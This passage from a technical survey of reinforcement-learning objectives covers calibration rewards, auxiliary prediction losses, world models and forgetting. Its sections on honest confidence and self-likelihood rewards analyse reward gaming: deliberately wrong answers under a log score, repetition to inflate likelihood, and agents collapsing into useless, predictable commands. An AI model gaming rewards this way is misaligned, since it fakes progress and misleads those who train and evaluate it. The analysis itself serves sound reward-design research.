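In image classification, the exact likelihood loss can be computed, so MaxRL can be compared with it directly. With enough samples, MaxRL came close to the results of training on the exact loss, while REINFORCE made hardly any progress when its starting accuracy was low. With a million mazes to train on, MaxRL using 4 samples per maze beat a standard policy gradient using 128, and MaxRL using 16 beat GRPO using 128.

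MaxRL's advantage was smaller on language models. A model with 360 million parameters learned GSM8K more slowly with MaxRL at first, but overtook models trained with other methods after about 30 passes through the data and lost less pass@k. On four mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained with MaxRL matched or beat those trained with GRPO in single-attempt accuracy. Their pass@k was higher than that of both the GRPO-trained and original models in seven of eight comparisons. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, MaxRL was 2.3 to 19.2 times as efficient as GRPO in its use of repeated samples.

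The weight 1/p may not be the best choice. Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, studies weights of p^(−γ), where γ = 0 is ordinary reinforcement learning and γ = 1 is maximum likelihood. The best γ depends on the measure of success, how easily training changes each prompt's success rate, and noise. Noise grows quickly at high γ. If one of 32 answers is correct, the update along that answer's gradient has a scale of 1/32 at γ = 0, 1 at γ = 1 and 16.5 at γ = 2. At high γ, a lucky guess or a wrong answer key would therefore have a large effect on training. Zheng supports the analysis with mathematics and a stylised example, not training runs.

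MaxRL's objective also differs from the log-probability reward for reference answers. Suppose two lines of reasoning are equally likely, and one gives the right answer a probability of 90% and the other 1%. The log-probability reward uses the average of the logarithms, −2.36, so it heavily penalises occasional bad reasoning. MaxRL approximates the logarithm of the average, −0.79, which depends mainly on whether some reasoning succeeds.

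### Rewarding honest confidence

A 0/1 reward pays a lucky guess as much as a certain answer, which encourages models to guess and gives them no reason to admit doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q, between 0 and 1, after its answer. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses

r = correct − (q − correct)²

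where "correct" is 1 or 0. The squared term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule for which lower is better. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence q equal to p, the probability that its answer is correct. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. When p = 0.3, stating 30% confidence gives an expected reward of 0.09, while stating 90% gives −0.27.

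If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, the model gains by giving an answer it knows to be wrong whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. If its best answer has probability p of being right and it honestly reports p as its confidence, its expected reward is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). At p = 0.3, that is about −0.31. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0, because the forecast is perfect.

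With a logarithmic penalty, increasing the reward for correctness shrinks the problem but never removes it, because the expected penalty exceeds any fixed multiple of p when p is small enough. The expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p), which never exceeds p, so a weight of 1 on correctness is just enough to remove the problem. With a weight of one half, deliberate errors would again give a higher expected reward at p = 0.3.

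Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so low confidence was often appropriate. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers. The classifier is a second model that estimates whether the RLVR model's answers are correct.

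| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR lost about a point of accuracy on HotpotQA but almost eliminated its calibration error there. On unfamiliar tests, its calibration error was still large, at 0.21. Good calibration also does not guarantee that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. On a measure of this ability where guessing scores 0.5, RLCR scored 0.69 on HotpotQA. Using the average probability of the RLVR model's answer tokens as its confidence scored slightly higher, at 0.72.

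The reward improved calibration more than the instruction to think about uncertainty did. Giving the RLVR model the same instruction reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error rose to 0.09 when it answered without analysing its uncertainty.

In mathematics, RLCR nearly matched RLVR's accuracy (72.7% versus 72.9%) and cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. Adding an SFT stage on written analyses of uncertainty reduced calibration error further, to 0.08, but lowered accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

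Accuracy fell more in later experiments. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained several models on mathematics problems and averaged the results over six mathematics tests.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy | Calibration error | Llama-8B accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 56.9% | 0.40 | 59.5% | 0.35 |
| RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 52.1% | 0.29 |
| RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 56.7% | 0.25 |

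The formula for RLCR suggests one reason. If a model's confidence is honest, a small increase in p, its probability of answering correctly, raises the expected reward by 2p times that increase. Under a 0/1 reward, the expected reward rises by the same amount as p. At p = 0.01, the RLCR multiplier is only 0.02, so RLCR puts little weight on improving at hard prompts, whereas MaxRL emphasizes them. GRPO's rescaling of rewards changes the exact numbers, and nobody has tested whether this explains the loss.

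RL-ARC asks the model for a second number, its confidence that the reasoning is sound. It penalizes the squared gap between the two confidences when the answer is right, and the square of the reasoning confidence when the answer is wrong. Lee and Lee report less overconfidence on unfamiliar subjects with RL-ARC than with RLCR or Behavioral Calibration. Behavioral Calibration, another 2026 method, draws its estimate from confidence statements throughout the reasoning.

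With the extra penalties, a model no longer maximizes its expected reward by stating its actual chance of being right. When both penalty weights are 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right does best by stating 40%. Models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar subjects, so lowering their stated confidence can improve measured calibration even though the reward is not a proper scoring rule.

### Likelihood as a reward for the model's own text

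In RPT and RLP, the text to predict comes from a document that the model cannot change. If the reward instead depends on the likelihood of the model's own output, the model can raise its reward by writing something easier to predict.

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* surveys earlier work and reports that rewards based on a model's own confidence, with no reference answer, tend to be gamed or to make outputs less varied. If the reward is the average log-likelihood per token, a model could easily raise it by repeating itself, because a phrase that has already appeared several times is highly predictable. For example, if a 50-token answer averages −1.50 per token, adding 100 tokens of repetition at −0.05 each raises the average to −0.53 without adding any new content.

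Rewarding the total log-likelihood instead of the average would reverse the incentive on length. Each extra token can only lower the total, so very short, stock answers would tend to get the highest reward.

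## Auxiliary prediction losses for agents trained by reward

An agent that plays a video game or types commands into a computer may earn a reward only once in hundreds of steps, but it sees the result of its last action at every step. Adding a prediction loss lets training use this information while keeping reward as the goal. The added loss is worthwhile if the agent earns more reward, even if its predictions have no other use.

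### Extra tasks for a shared network

An early example is UNREAL, an agent for video games and three-dimensional mazes. Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, built it on A3C, a policy-gradient method whose network also estimates value, the total future reward to expect from a situation. They added three terms to the A3C loss:

loss = L_A3C + λ₁ · L_reward + λ₂ · L_pixels + λ₃ · L_value

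- L_reward is a likelihood loss. From three recent frames, the network predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero.
- L_pixels trains extra policies, one for each cell of a grid laid over the screen, to change the pixels in that cell as much as possible.
- L_value trains the value estimate again on stored recent experience.

The auxiliary tasks share layers with the main policy, so features that help with one are available to the others. Because rewards are rare, half of the sequences used to train reward prediction are chosen to end in a reward. This distorts the predicted probabilities, but the agent never uses them to choose actions.

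L_pixels is itself a reinforcement learning loss with an invented reward. Jaderberg and colleagues argue that a network can learn to reconstruct an image without learning how to change what is in it, which an agent needs to know. UNREAL also did better than a version of A3C with an added image-reconstruction loss. In the mazes, UNREAL averaged 87% of an expert human's score, against 54% for A3C alone, and learned about ten times as fast.

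### World models that predict images, and one that does not

A world model predicts what actions will lead to, so an agent can practise or plan without acting. The agent Dreamer learns one by compressing each image into a code z and keeping a memory h of earlier steps. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) gives the loss as

loss = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 · L_rep

*DyMoDreamer* (2025), which describes a variant, writes the first term as a sum of three likelihood losses. Leaving out the variant's extra inputs, it is

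L_pred = −ln p(image | h, z) − ln p(reward | h, z) − ln p(episode continues | h, z)

L_dyn is the KL divergence from the code computed with the new image to a forecast made from memory alone, and it trains the forecast. L_rep is the same divergence, but it trains the code to be easier to forecast. L_rep has a small weight because a large one could push the code to carry no information, which would make it perfectly predictable. The policy then learns to earn reward in sequences that the world model generates.

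An image loss covers every pixel, including scenery that has no bearing on the score. MuZero leaves images out of its loss. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained it to predict three quantities over several future steps k:

loss = Σₖ [reward error + value error + policy error] + c · ‖θ‖²

The last term keeps the parameters θ small. The reward target is the reward the agent actually received. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) explains that the policy target is how often a tree search visited each possible move. The value target is the final result in board games. In Atari games, it combines the next few rewards with the search's estimate of the rewards after that. The model therefore learns partly from its own decisions as improved by the search, and its internal states need not resemble the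 real ones.

MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero at Go, although it had to learn the consequences of the rules that AlphaZero was given. With 200 million frames of experience per game, a version of MuZero reached a median of 731% of human scores on 57 Atari games, compared with 431% for the best earlier agent without a world model. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced the loss with a standard one that trains only action values, the score on Ms. Pac-Man was much lower. They removed the search in the same test, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of the prediction loss.

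### Better predictions, worse decisions

Many methods train the world model and the policy for different goals. They train the model to maximise the log-likelihood of recorded transitions, Σ log p(s′ | s, a), where action a led from state s to state s′. The agent then picks the actions that the model predicts will earn the most reward.

The usual justification is a theorem that Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, restate. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let each step's reward count γ times as much as the one before, and let ε be the average KL divergence from the true transitions to the model's. For the policy that collected the data, the model's estimate of total reward is then wrong by at most

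√2 · γ · √ε / (1 − γ)²

A perfect likelihood therefore guarantees a correct estimate, but the guarantee is weak otherwise. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 1,400, even though the total reward cannot exceed 100.

In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Lambert, Amos and colleagues tested whether models that predict better also earn more reward. They trained 1,000 models of cartpole, a task in which a cart balances a pole, and 2,400 models of the running robot HalfCheetah. Models that assigned higher likelihood to recordings of expert behaviour tended to earn more reward, but there was no clear relationship on data covering the whole range of states.

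They then took a cartpole model with a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 and the likelihood rose slightly. This search proves that such models exist, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces them. In ordinary training on cartpole, however, reward also peaked and then declined while the prediction loss on held-out data was still improving.

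Giving more weight to transitions near the best path helped when data were scarce, but it required knowing that path in advance, which the agent is supposed to find.

### Counting only the errors that matter

In 2017 Farahmand and colleagues proposed a loss that counts a prediction error only if it changes the value estimate. Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Value Gradient Weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

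average over recorded transitions of [V(s′) − average of V(ŝ)]²

where V is the value function and ŝ is a next state drawn from the model. Suppose value is 10 times a robot's position and does not depend on the brightness of the wall behind it. One model gets the position wrong by 1 and the brightness right, and another gets the position right and the brightness wrong by 5. Squared error prefers the first model, by 1 to 25. The value-aware loss prefers the second, by 0 to 100.

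The true value function is unknown while the model is learning. The original method guarded against the worst case over a whole class of value functions, which is hard to compute for neural networks. A 2018 version used the agent's current estimate instead. In practice, value-aware losses often did worse than plain likelihood, and Voelcker and colleagues identify two reasons:

- The value estimate is meaningful only near states the agent has visited. A model can reach a low loss by predicting an impossible state that happens to have the right estimated value.
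- The value estimate keeps changing. After an update, the impossible state no longer has the right value, and the model may be too far from the real next state to recover.

Both problems appeared in a small neural network trained on a pendulum task. The value-aware loss converged for the first value function but diverged soon after the next update. With a linear model, which is less flexible, it worked better than the alternatives.

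Their remedy assumes that the model's errors are small, so the change in value is approximately the slope of V times the error. They then penalise each dimension j of the state separately:

Σⱼ (∂V/∂sⱼ)² · (ŝⱼ − s′ⱼ)²

This loss is squared error with more weight on the dimensions to which value is sensitive. It penalizes the error in each dimension separately, because otherwise a large error in one dimension could cancel a large error in another.

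On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the new loss did no better than likelihood when the network was large. With a network of two small layers, the likelihood-trained model could not keep the robot upright, while performance barely dropped with the new loss. The new loss also did better with 15 irrelevant dimensions added to the state, though both methods failed with 20. Value-awareness helps most when a model cannot learn everything.

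MuZero's value loss belongs to the same family. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that these losses, as normally used, do not always recover the correct model and value function. This can happen when training compares one sampled prediction with one real outcome. If the next state is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability, a correct model's sample differs from the outcome half the time, for an average squared error of 50. A model that always predicts a state worth 5 gets the average value right and has an error of only 25, even though that state never occurs.

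A combination may work better than either extreme. Wei and colleagues report that TD-MPC, which predicts value, reward and its own next internal state, substantially outperformed Dreamer across 104 control tasks.

### Language agents that predict the terminal's reply

When a language model works as an agent, its observations are text, so the next-token loss applies to them directly. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, trained agents that issue commands to a computer terminal. Standard GRPO updates only the tokens the model wrote. ECHO adds a likelihood loss on the terminal's replies:

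loss = L_GRPO + λ · (likelihood loss on terminal output)

The model already processes the replies to its commands when choosing the next one, so the prediction loss needs no new samples and almost no extra computation. It also provides a training signal when every attempt fails and GRPO provides none.

On TerminalBench-2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, ECHO raised the success rate of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 2.70% to 5.17% and a 14-billion-parameter model from 5.17% to 10.79%. With five attempts per task, the smaller model's successes rose from 12 to 23. On 100 easier held-out tasks, the smaller model's rate rose from 54.9% to 63.7% and the larger model's from 60.3% to 65.0%. ECHO barely helped a model that had first gone through SFT on about 15,000 expert demonstrations, raising its TerminalBench-2.0 rate from 7.64% to 7.87%, perhaps because the demonstrations had already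 taught it how terminals respond.

GRPO alone made the agents more successful but hardly any better at predicting terminal output. ECHO cut the 8-billion-parameter model's loss per token from 0.29 to 0.07 on recordings of another model attempting the easier tasks.

The useful range of λ was 0.01 to 0.05. At 0.2, some runs collapsed into issuing useless commands whose output was easy to predict. The loss's gradient passes only through the prediction of the reply, so the loss does not directly reward choosing predictable commands. The collapse probably began because prediction and action share parameters, then worsened as it made the training data more repetitive.

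Shrivastava and colleagues also switched reward off and continued training with the prediction loss alone. Success at the best checkpoint rose by 10.0 percentage points on a set of Python tasks and by 5.2 points on a mixed set, after they discarded attempts with invalid commands. On a third set it fell by 3.9 points. They suggest that the Python tasks benefited because error messages and printed values point directly to the next step.

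### Choosing what to predict

Observations also contain product codes, random names and other text that no model could foresee. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, use the same kind of joint loss with three changes:

1. They apply the prediction loss only after the 75% of actions about which the policy was least certain, as measured by the average of −log p over the action's tokens. Routine actions teach little about consequences.
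2. They replace −log p with 1 − p for each observed token and skip tokens with a probability above 20%. As in dynamic fine-tuning, very improbable tokens then have little effect on the update.
3. They weight the loss for each group of attempts by 1 minus the group's average reward as a share of the maximum. If six of eight attempts succeed, the weight is 0.25, and if all fail, it is 1.

The table shows success rates for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on household tasks (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop).

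| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 70.0% | 60.6% |
| With all three changes | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| Weight fixed at 1 | 75.5% | 67.0% |
| Ordinary likelihood loss | 68.5% | 57.2% |
| Observations shuffled among actions | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| Random tokens as targets | 69.8% | 60.8% |

The last two rows are controls, which show that the gain depends on matching actions with their real consequences, not just on having extra gradients. The added loss helped most where reward alone failed. A small Llama model succeeded in 4.0% of WebShop tasks with GRPO alone and 62.2% with the added loss. On questions that required web-style searches, the gain over GRPO was only about one point.

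The ordinary likelihood loss did worse than no prediction loss, which seems to contradict ECHO's results. The difference in weights may explain this. Lu and colleagues let the weight go as high as 1 and did not test the likelihood loss at 0.05 or below, where ECHO worked best.

Ran, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model What Matters*, gave the prediction loss a low weight of 0.02 and still found that predicting full observations sometimes hurt performance. Their method selects parts of each observation as targets. It splits the text into sentences or page elements, shows the model one piece at a time in place of the whole observation, and measures the probability the model assigns to the agent's actual next response. Only pieces scoring at least half a standard deviation above the average become targets, and a target's weight falls as the model learns to predict it.

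| Training | Qwen3-1.7B, multi-step questions | Qwen3-1.7B, WebShop | Qwen3-8B, multi-step questions | Qwen3-8B, WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 18.9% | 37.8% | 35.8% | 43.8% |
| Full observations | 17.7% | 40.4% | 38.2% | 45.0% |
| Selected targets | 22.1% | 43.2% | 40.5% | 47.2% |

The drop from 18.9% to 17.7% is weak evidence of harm. Both figures are averages of four equally weighted tests, one of which has only 125 questions. Five questions on that test account for most of the difference, and without that test the drop is about 0.2 points. Ran and colleagues saw further small drops in five of 12 comparisons with other models and algorithms, and all five drops were on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Larger models consistently gained from full observations on these question sets. This fits the Hopper result, where irrelevant detail harmed small networks most.

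The selection method treats text as important if it makes the agent's actual response more probable, even if that response was a mistake.

### Predicting several tokens ahead

Some language models have extra modules, called multi-token prediction heads, that predict tokens beyond the next one. They improve pretraining and can speed up text generation. During reinforcement learning, developers usually stop the heads' gradients from reaching the main model because those gradients make the main model worse.

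Wang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Training of Multi-Token Prediction in Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Coefficient Calibration*, analyse a single training step. Up to constants that depend on the learning rate and the curvature of the objective, the heads' contribution to expected reward is at least

λ · c − λ² · v² / 2

Here λ is the weight of the heads' loss, c is the inner product of the heads' gradient and the reward gradient, and v² is the squared length of the heads' gradient. The first term is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions. The second term is a penalty for any extra movement.

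With a likelihood loss, c is close to zero. The heads learn from text the model has just written, so the loss raises the probability of good and bad answers alike, while the reward gradient weights answers by how far they are above or below average, and those weights sum to zero. The likelihood loss therefore does harm with almost no benefit to offset it. If the heads use the reward-weighted loss instead, c starts out positive but shrinks during training. With v² = 1 and a loss weight of 0.4, the net effect is +0.08 when c = 0.4 and −0.04 once c has fallen to 0.1.

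The expression is highest at λ = c/v², so the proposed method keeps the reward-weighted loss and sets λ at every step to a constant times this ratio. Computing full gradients would make training more than five times slower, so the method estimates the ratio from changes in the log-probabilities of sampled tokens. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Gradient from the heads | MiMo-7B | GLM-4.5-Air |
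|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 58.9% | 65.9% |
| Likelihood loss | 47.7% | 54.8% |
| Reward-weighted loss, fixed λ | 57.4% | 64.4% |
| Reward-weighted loss, calibrated λ | 61.7% | 67.6% |

More than half of the gain over blocking on MiMo-7B comes from one test, the 2025 AIME. The theory also fits the results only loosely. Raising a fixed λ from 0.1 to 1.0 should multiply the harm by 100, but average accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 56.6%.

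This analysis does not rule out ECHO, which also adds a likelihood loss that ignores reward. ECHO's targets are a terminal's replies, which contain information that the model did not have, while the heads' targets are the model's own words. The analysis also covers only the immediate effect of one step, so it leaves out benefits that build up as an agent learns how its environment behaves.

### Active inference

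Active inference, an approach from neuroscience, describes prediction and reward in the same terms. It expresses preferences as a prior distribution over observations o:

p̃(o) ∝ exp(r(o))

The logarithm of this prior is the reward minus a constant, so seeking observations that are probable under p̃ is the same as seeking reward. p̃ describes only what the agent wants. Unlike the tilted distribution in RLHF, it does not include a predictive model, so the agent needs a separate model of what will happen.

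The agent chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy:

G = −(expected reward) − (expected information gain) + constant

Information gain is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the hidden state of the world. If a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, looking through a window to find out which gains ln 2 nats, or about 0.69. An agent that only maximizes reward would also look first if it planned far enough ahead, because knowing where the prize is helps it win. Active inference gives an agent a reason to look even if the prize is worthless. This built-in reason to explore is useful because planning exactly under uncertainty usually takes too much computation.

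Researchers disagree about where this bonus comes from. If the theory's account of perception is extended to future observations in the most direct way, the information term takes the opposite sign, which would discourage exploration, so the bonus needs a separate justification. Wei and colleagues consider it an open question whether one objective can cover both learning and acting.

A related method infers the policy and the world model together, treating exp(reward) as the probability that behaviour was optimal. Its best world model multiplies the true probability of each next state by the exponential of that state's value. If a gamble gives a reward of 2 or 0 with equal probability, this model assigns a probability of 88% to the reward of 2. The gamble's value under the method's objective is 1.43, although its average reward is 1, so the agent would turn down a guaranteed reward of 1.4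 to take it. Earlier methods of this kind avoid the problem by keeping the true dynamics fixed and inferring only the policy.

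## When fidelity to the data and reward conflict

A likelihood loss and a reward favour the same model when the highest-reward outputs are also the ones in the data, as with worked solutions whose answers have passed a check. They can also be compatible when they apply to different inputs. For example, a model can earn reward on mathematics problems while a likelihood loss on French text maintains its French, if the network has enough capacity for both.

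In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on English and Spanish, then trained them further on Spanish alone, with a penalty for changing their predictions on text they had generated themselves. The penalty nearly eliminated forgetting in one model. Another had been pretrained so much that it was close to the limit of what it could store, and it could learn more only by losing some of what it had already learned.

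Conflict arises in three situations:

- The data contain a lot of behaviour that earns little reward, such as common misconceptions in web text.
- The data contain many valid outputs, but training on reward concentrates on one of them.
- Updates that raise reward on one task disturb predictions on another, because both use the same parameters.

### What each anchor preserves

Suppose people answer a question with A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and only B earns a reward. Let p be the model's probability of B. The likelihood loss is lowest at p = 0.2, but expected reward is highest at p = 1. To get a value in between, a developer can add an anchor, a term that ties the policy to the data or to a predictive model.

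If the anchor is a likelihood loss with weight λ, the objective is

J = p + λ · [0.8 · ln(1 − p) + 0.2 · ln p]

Its derivative is zero when 1 + λ · [0.2/p − 0.8/(1 − p)] = 0. Multiplying by p(1 − p) gives p² − (1 − λ)p − 0.2λ = 0, and therefore

p = [1 − λ + √((1 − λ)² + 0.8λ)] / 2

If the anchor is instead a KL penalty with weight β, and the reference model matches the data, the best policy is the tilted distribution. It multiplies B's reference probability by e^(1/β) and renormalises:

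p = 0.2 · e^(1/β) / [0.8 + 0.2 · e^(1/β)] = 1 / [1 + 4 · e^(−1/β)]

| Weight | B, likelihood loss | A, likelihood loss | B, KL penalty | A, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.447 | 0.553 | 0.405 | 0.595 |
| 0.5 | 0.653 | 0.347 | 0.649 | 0.351 |
| 0.1 | 0.922 | 0.078 | 0.9998 | 0.00018 |
| 0.01 | 0.992 | 0.008 | almost 1 | about 10⁻⁴³ |

At high weights, the KL penalty leaves A with slightly more probability than the likelihood loss does, but below a weight of about 0.49 it leaves A with less. As the weight approaches zero, A's probability under the likelihood loss shrinks in proportion to the weight, at about 0.8λ. Under the KL penalty, it is about 4 · e^(−1/β), which falls exponentially in 1/β.

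The likelihood loss, which corresponds to forward KL, grows without bound as A's probability approaches zero. The KL penalty is a reverse KL, so reducing A's probability to zero adds only β · ln 5 to the loss, or 0.16 at β = 0.1, and raises expected reward by 0.8.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that under a KL penalty the best policy gives some probability to every output the reference model might produce. Its conclusion that the penalty prevents collapse is too strong, because that probability can be tiny. At β = 0.1, A appears only about once in 5,500 samples.

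The likelihood anchor also has limits. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) argues that neither direction of KL reliably preserves several strategies, and that the forward direction is vulnerable to very large rewards. In the example, raising B's reward from 1 to 10 has the same effect as dividing λ by 10, so at λ = 0.1, A would drop from 7.8% to 0.8%.

The KL penalty gives the better result if A is a misconception, but the likelihood loss does less damage if A is a good answer that the reward undervalues. With either anchor, the model's probabilities are no longer calibrated forecasts of what people will answer. The lowest possible prediction loss on these data is 0.50, but at a weight of 0.1 the loss is 2.05 with the likelihood anchor and 6.89 with the KL penalty. A calibration reward such as RLCR does not fix this, because it trains the model to predict whether its own answers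 are correct, not what people will answer.

### Several correct answers

Suppose that B covers two correct answers, B₁ with 15% of the data and B₂ with 5%, and that each earns a reward of 1. With either anchor, the optimum keeps them at 3 to 1. Without an anchor, training increases that ratio. If the model has one adjustable score per answer, the exact policy gradient raises the score of each correct answer in proportion to its current probability. B₁'s score therefore rises three times as fast as B₂'s at the start, and by the time A has fallen to 1%, the ratio of B₁ to B₂ is about 38 to 1.

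Language models show a similar pattern. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) reviews studies in which RLVR raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k, because probability concentrated on solutions that were already likely under the base model.

A KL penalty may not prevent this if the network cannot represent the tilted distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* tested models that choose each symbol based only on the previous one, which makes them too simple to keep their outputs both valid and varied. At β = 0.02, 99.6% of their outputs were valid, but their KL divergence from the ideal distribution over valid outputs was 5.86. Fitting the same kind of model to that distribution by forward KL reduced the divergence to 0.95, but only 43% of its outputs were valid.

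How much a KL penalty hurts performance also depends on the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tried penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.3 on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and compared them with replay, which trains on verified solutions found earlier. On PantryPlan, a weight of 0.3 gave a diversity score of 0.93 and a pass@8 of 82.5%, compared with 0.56 and 79.7% for replay. On MathIR, the same weight gave a pass@8 of only 20.7%, compared with 81.6% for replay. Before training, the model already had a diversity score of 0.91 on PantryPlan, so keeping it close to its starting point preserved useful diversity.

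Changing the direction of the penalty can help, as the A/B example suggests. In experiments reported in *The Choice of Divergence*, a forward KL penalty preserved several styles of solution, while a reverse KL penalty left only one. Pass@k fell with the reverse penalty and with no penalty.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to expected reward itself and proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the probability the model gives that outcome. If training treats that probability as a constant, the average update changes from p · r · ∇log p to r · ∇log p, summed over outcomes. This is a likelihood update whose target gives each outcome a probability proportional to its reward. B₁ and B₂ would each end at 50%, so the method keeps both outcomes but not their frequencies in the data.

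### Replaying past successes

A model can also lose solutions it discovered during training. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) studied this using GRPO on a fixed set of problems with no KL penalty. Only problems with both right and wrong answers produce an update, so the problems the model learns from change as it trains. If a correct solution becomes too rare to sample, reward can no longer reinforce it.

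They divide the change in average success rate into two parts:

net gain = attained gain − unrecovered loss

Attained gain is how far success on each problem rose from the start to that problem's best checkpoint, and unrecovered loss is how far it has fallen since. For Qwen3-8B on mathematics, the net gain of 10.7 points was an attained gain of 28.2 minus an unrecovered loss of 17.5.

To isolate the effect of the changing data, Shen and colleagues saved the successful answers from RL runs and used them for SFT on fresh copies of the original models. One copy trained on the answers in their original order and another on the same answers shuffled. The original order caused more unrecovered loss in all six settings and lower pass@64 in five.

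The remedy adds a likelihood loss on stored correct answers, averaged over each answer's tokens and weighted by 0.1. The method favours problems the model has recently failed and avoids repeating the same problem too soon. The added loss is like the likelihood loss in the A/B example, but its data contain only B. It keeps training the model towards rare solutions without raising the probability of answers that earn no reward.

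| Model and task | Pass@1, RL → with replay | Pass@64, RL → with replay | Unrecovered loss, RL → with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 34.4% → 41.3% | 68.8% → 75.5% | 17.5 → 4.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | 19.7% → 19.9% | 42.7% → 57.8% | 7.7 → 1.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, coding | 63.0% → 65.2% | 70.3% → 83.7% | 7.9 → 4.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, coding | 60.5% → 59.6% | 69.8% → 77.9% | 9.1 → 6.6 |
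| Qwen2.5-3B, letter arithmetic | 31.8% → 58.6% | 31.8% → 59.4% | 0.2 → 1.7 |

Replay raised pass@64 in all eight settings tested, including the five shown here, but its effect on pass@1 was often small. It also slowed some learning, reducing Qwen3-8B's attained gain from 28.2 to 22.1 points. In letter arithmetic, standard RL largely stopped improving within 150 steps because the sampled answers to almost every problem were by then all right or all wrong. Standard RL's unrecovered loss was low there because it had learned so little.

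A KL penalty protected coding ability fairly well, since the original model could already solve most of the problems within 64 attempts. On mathematics, it left more of the loss unrecovered than replay did. A KL penalty penalizes divergence from the original model, so it cannot specifically protect solutions found later. It also did not consistently prevent collapse at high learning rates, where training with replay remained stable.

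### Does on-policy training forget less?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that RL often damages other abilities less than SFT does because, among the policies that solve a new task, on-policy training finds one close to the original model. They measured closeness by the KL divergence from the original model to the trained one on the new task's inputs. A curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in language models.

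In the image experiment, a network learned to recognize digits and clothing, and was then trained only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit. SFT on arbitrary correct labels harmed clothing recognition more than RL did, but SFT on the correct labels closest to the network's original predictions harmed it less than RL. Forgetting therefore depended more on which solution training reached than on whether training used reward.

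Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, with a 0/1 reward and a convex set of possible policies, policy gradient converges to the fully rewarded policy closest to the starting policy. In the A/B example, that policy gives B₁ 75% and B₂ 25%, and its divergence from the original is ln 5, or 1.61. Demonstrations that always use B₂ would lead to a divergence of 3.00. But the proof treats training as alternating between reweighting outputs by reward and fitting the result, whereas ordinary gradient ascent on separate scores produced the ratio of 38 to 1. The convexity assumption also generally fails for the policies that a neural network can represent.

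A simpler explanation for much of the forgetting under SFT is that the learning rate was too high. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated comparisons from the research that had favoured on-policy training. On a tool-use task, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced SFT's new-task accuracy by 1.03 points but kept the model's score on other abilities 9.27 points higher. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B, retuned SFT matched GRPO's gain with essentially no forgetting.

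Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, but SFT then did worse than RL on the new task, even with more passes through the data. Batch size may explain part of the disagreement, since smaller batches allow more updates per pass. Chen and colleagues found that SFT caused much less forgetting if the model generated fresh training answers at the start of each pass, so fully on-policy sampling was unnecessary in their experiments too.

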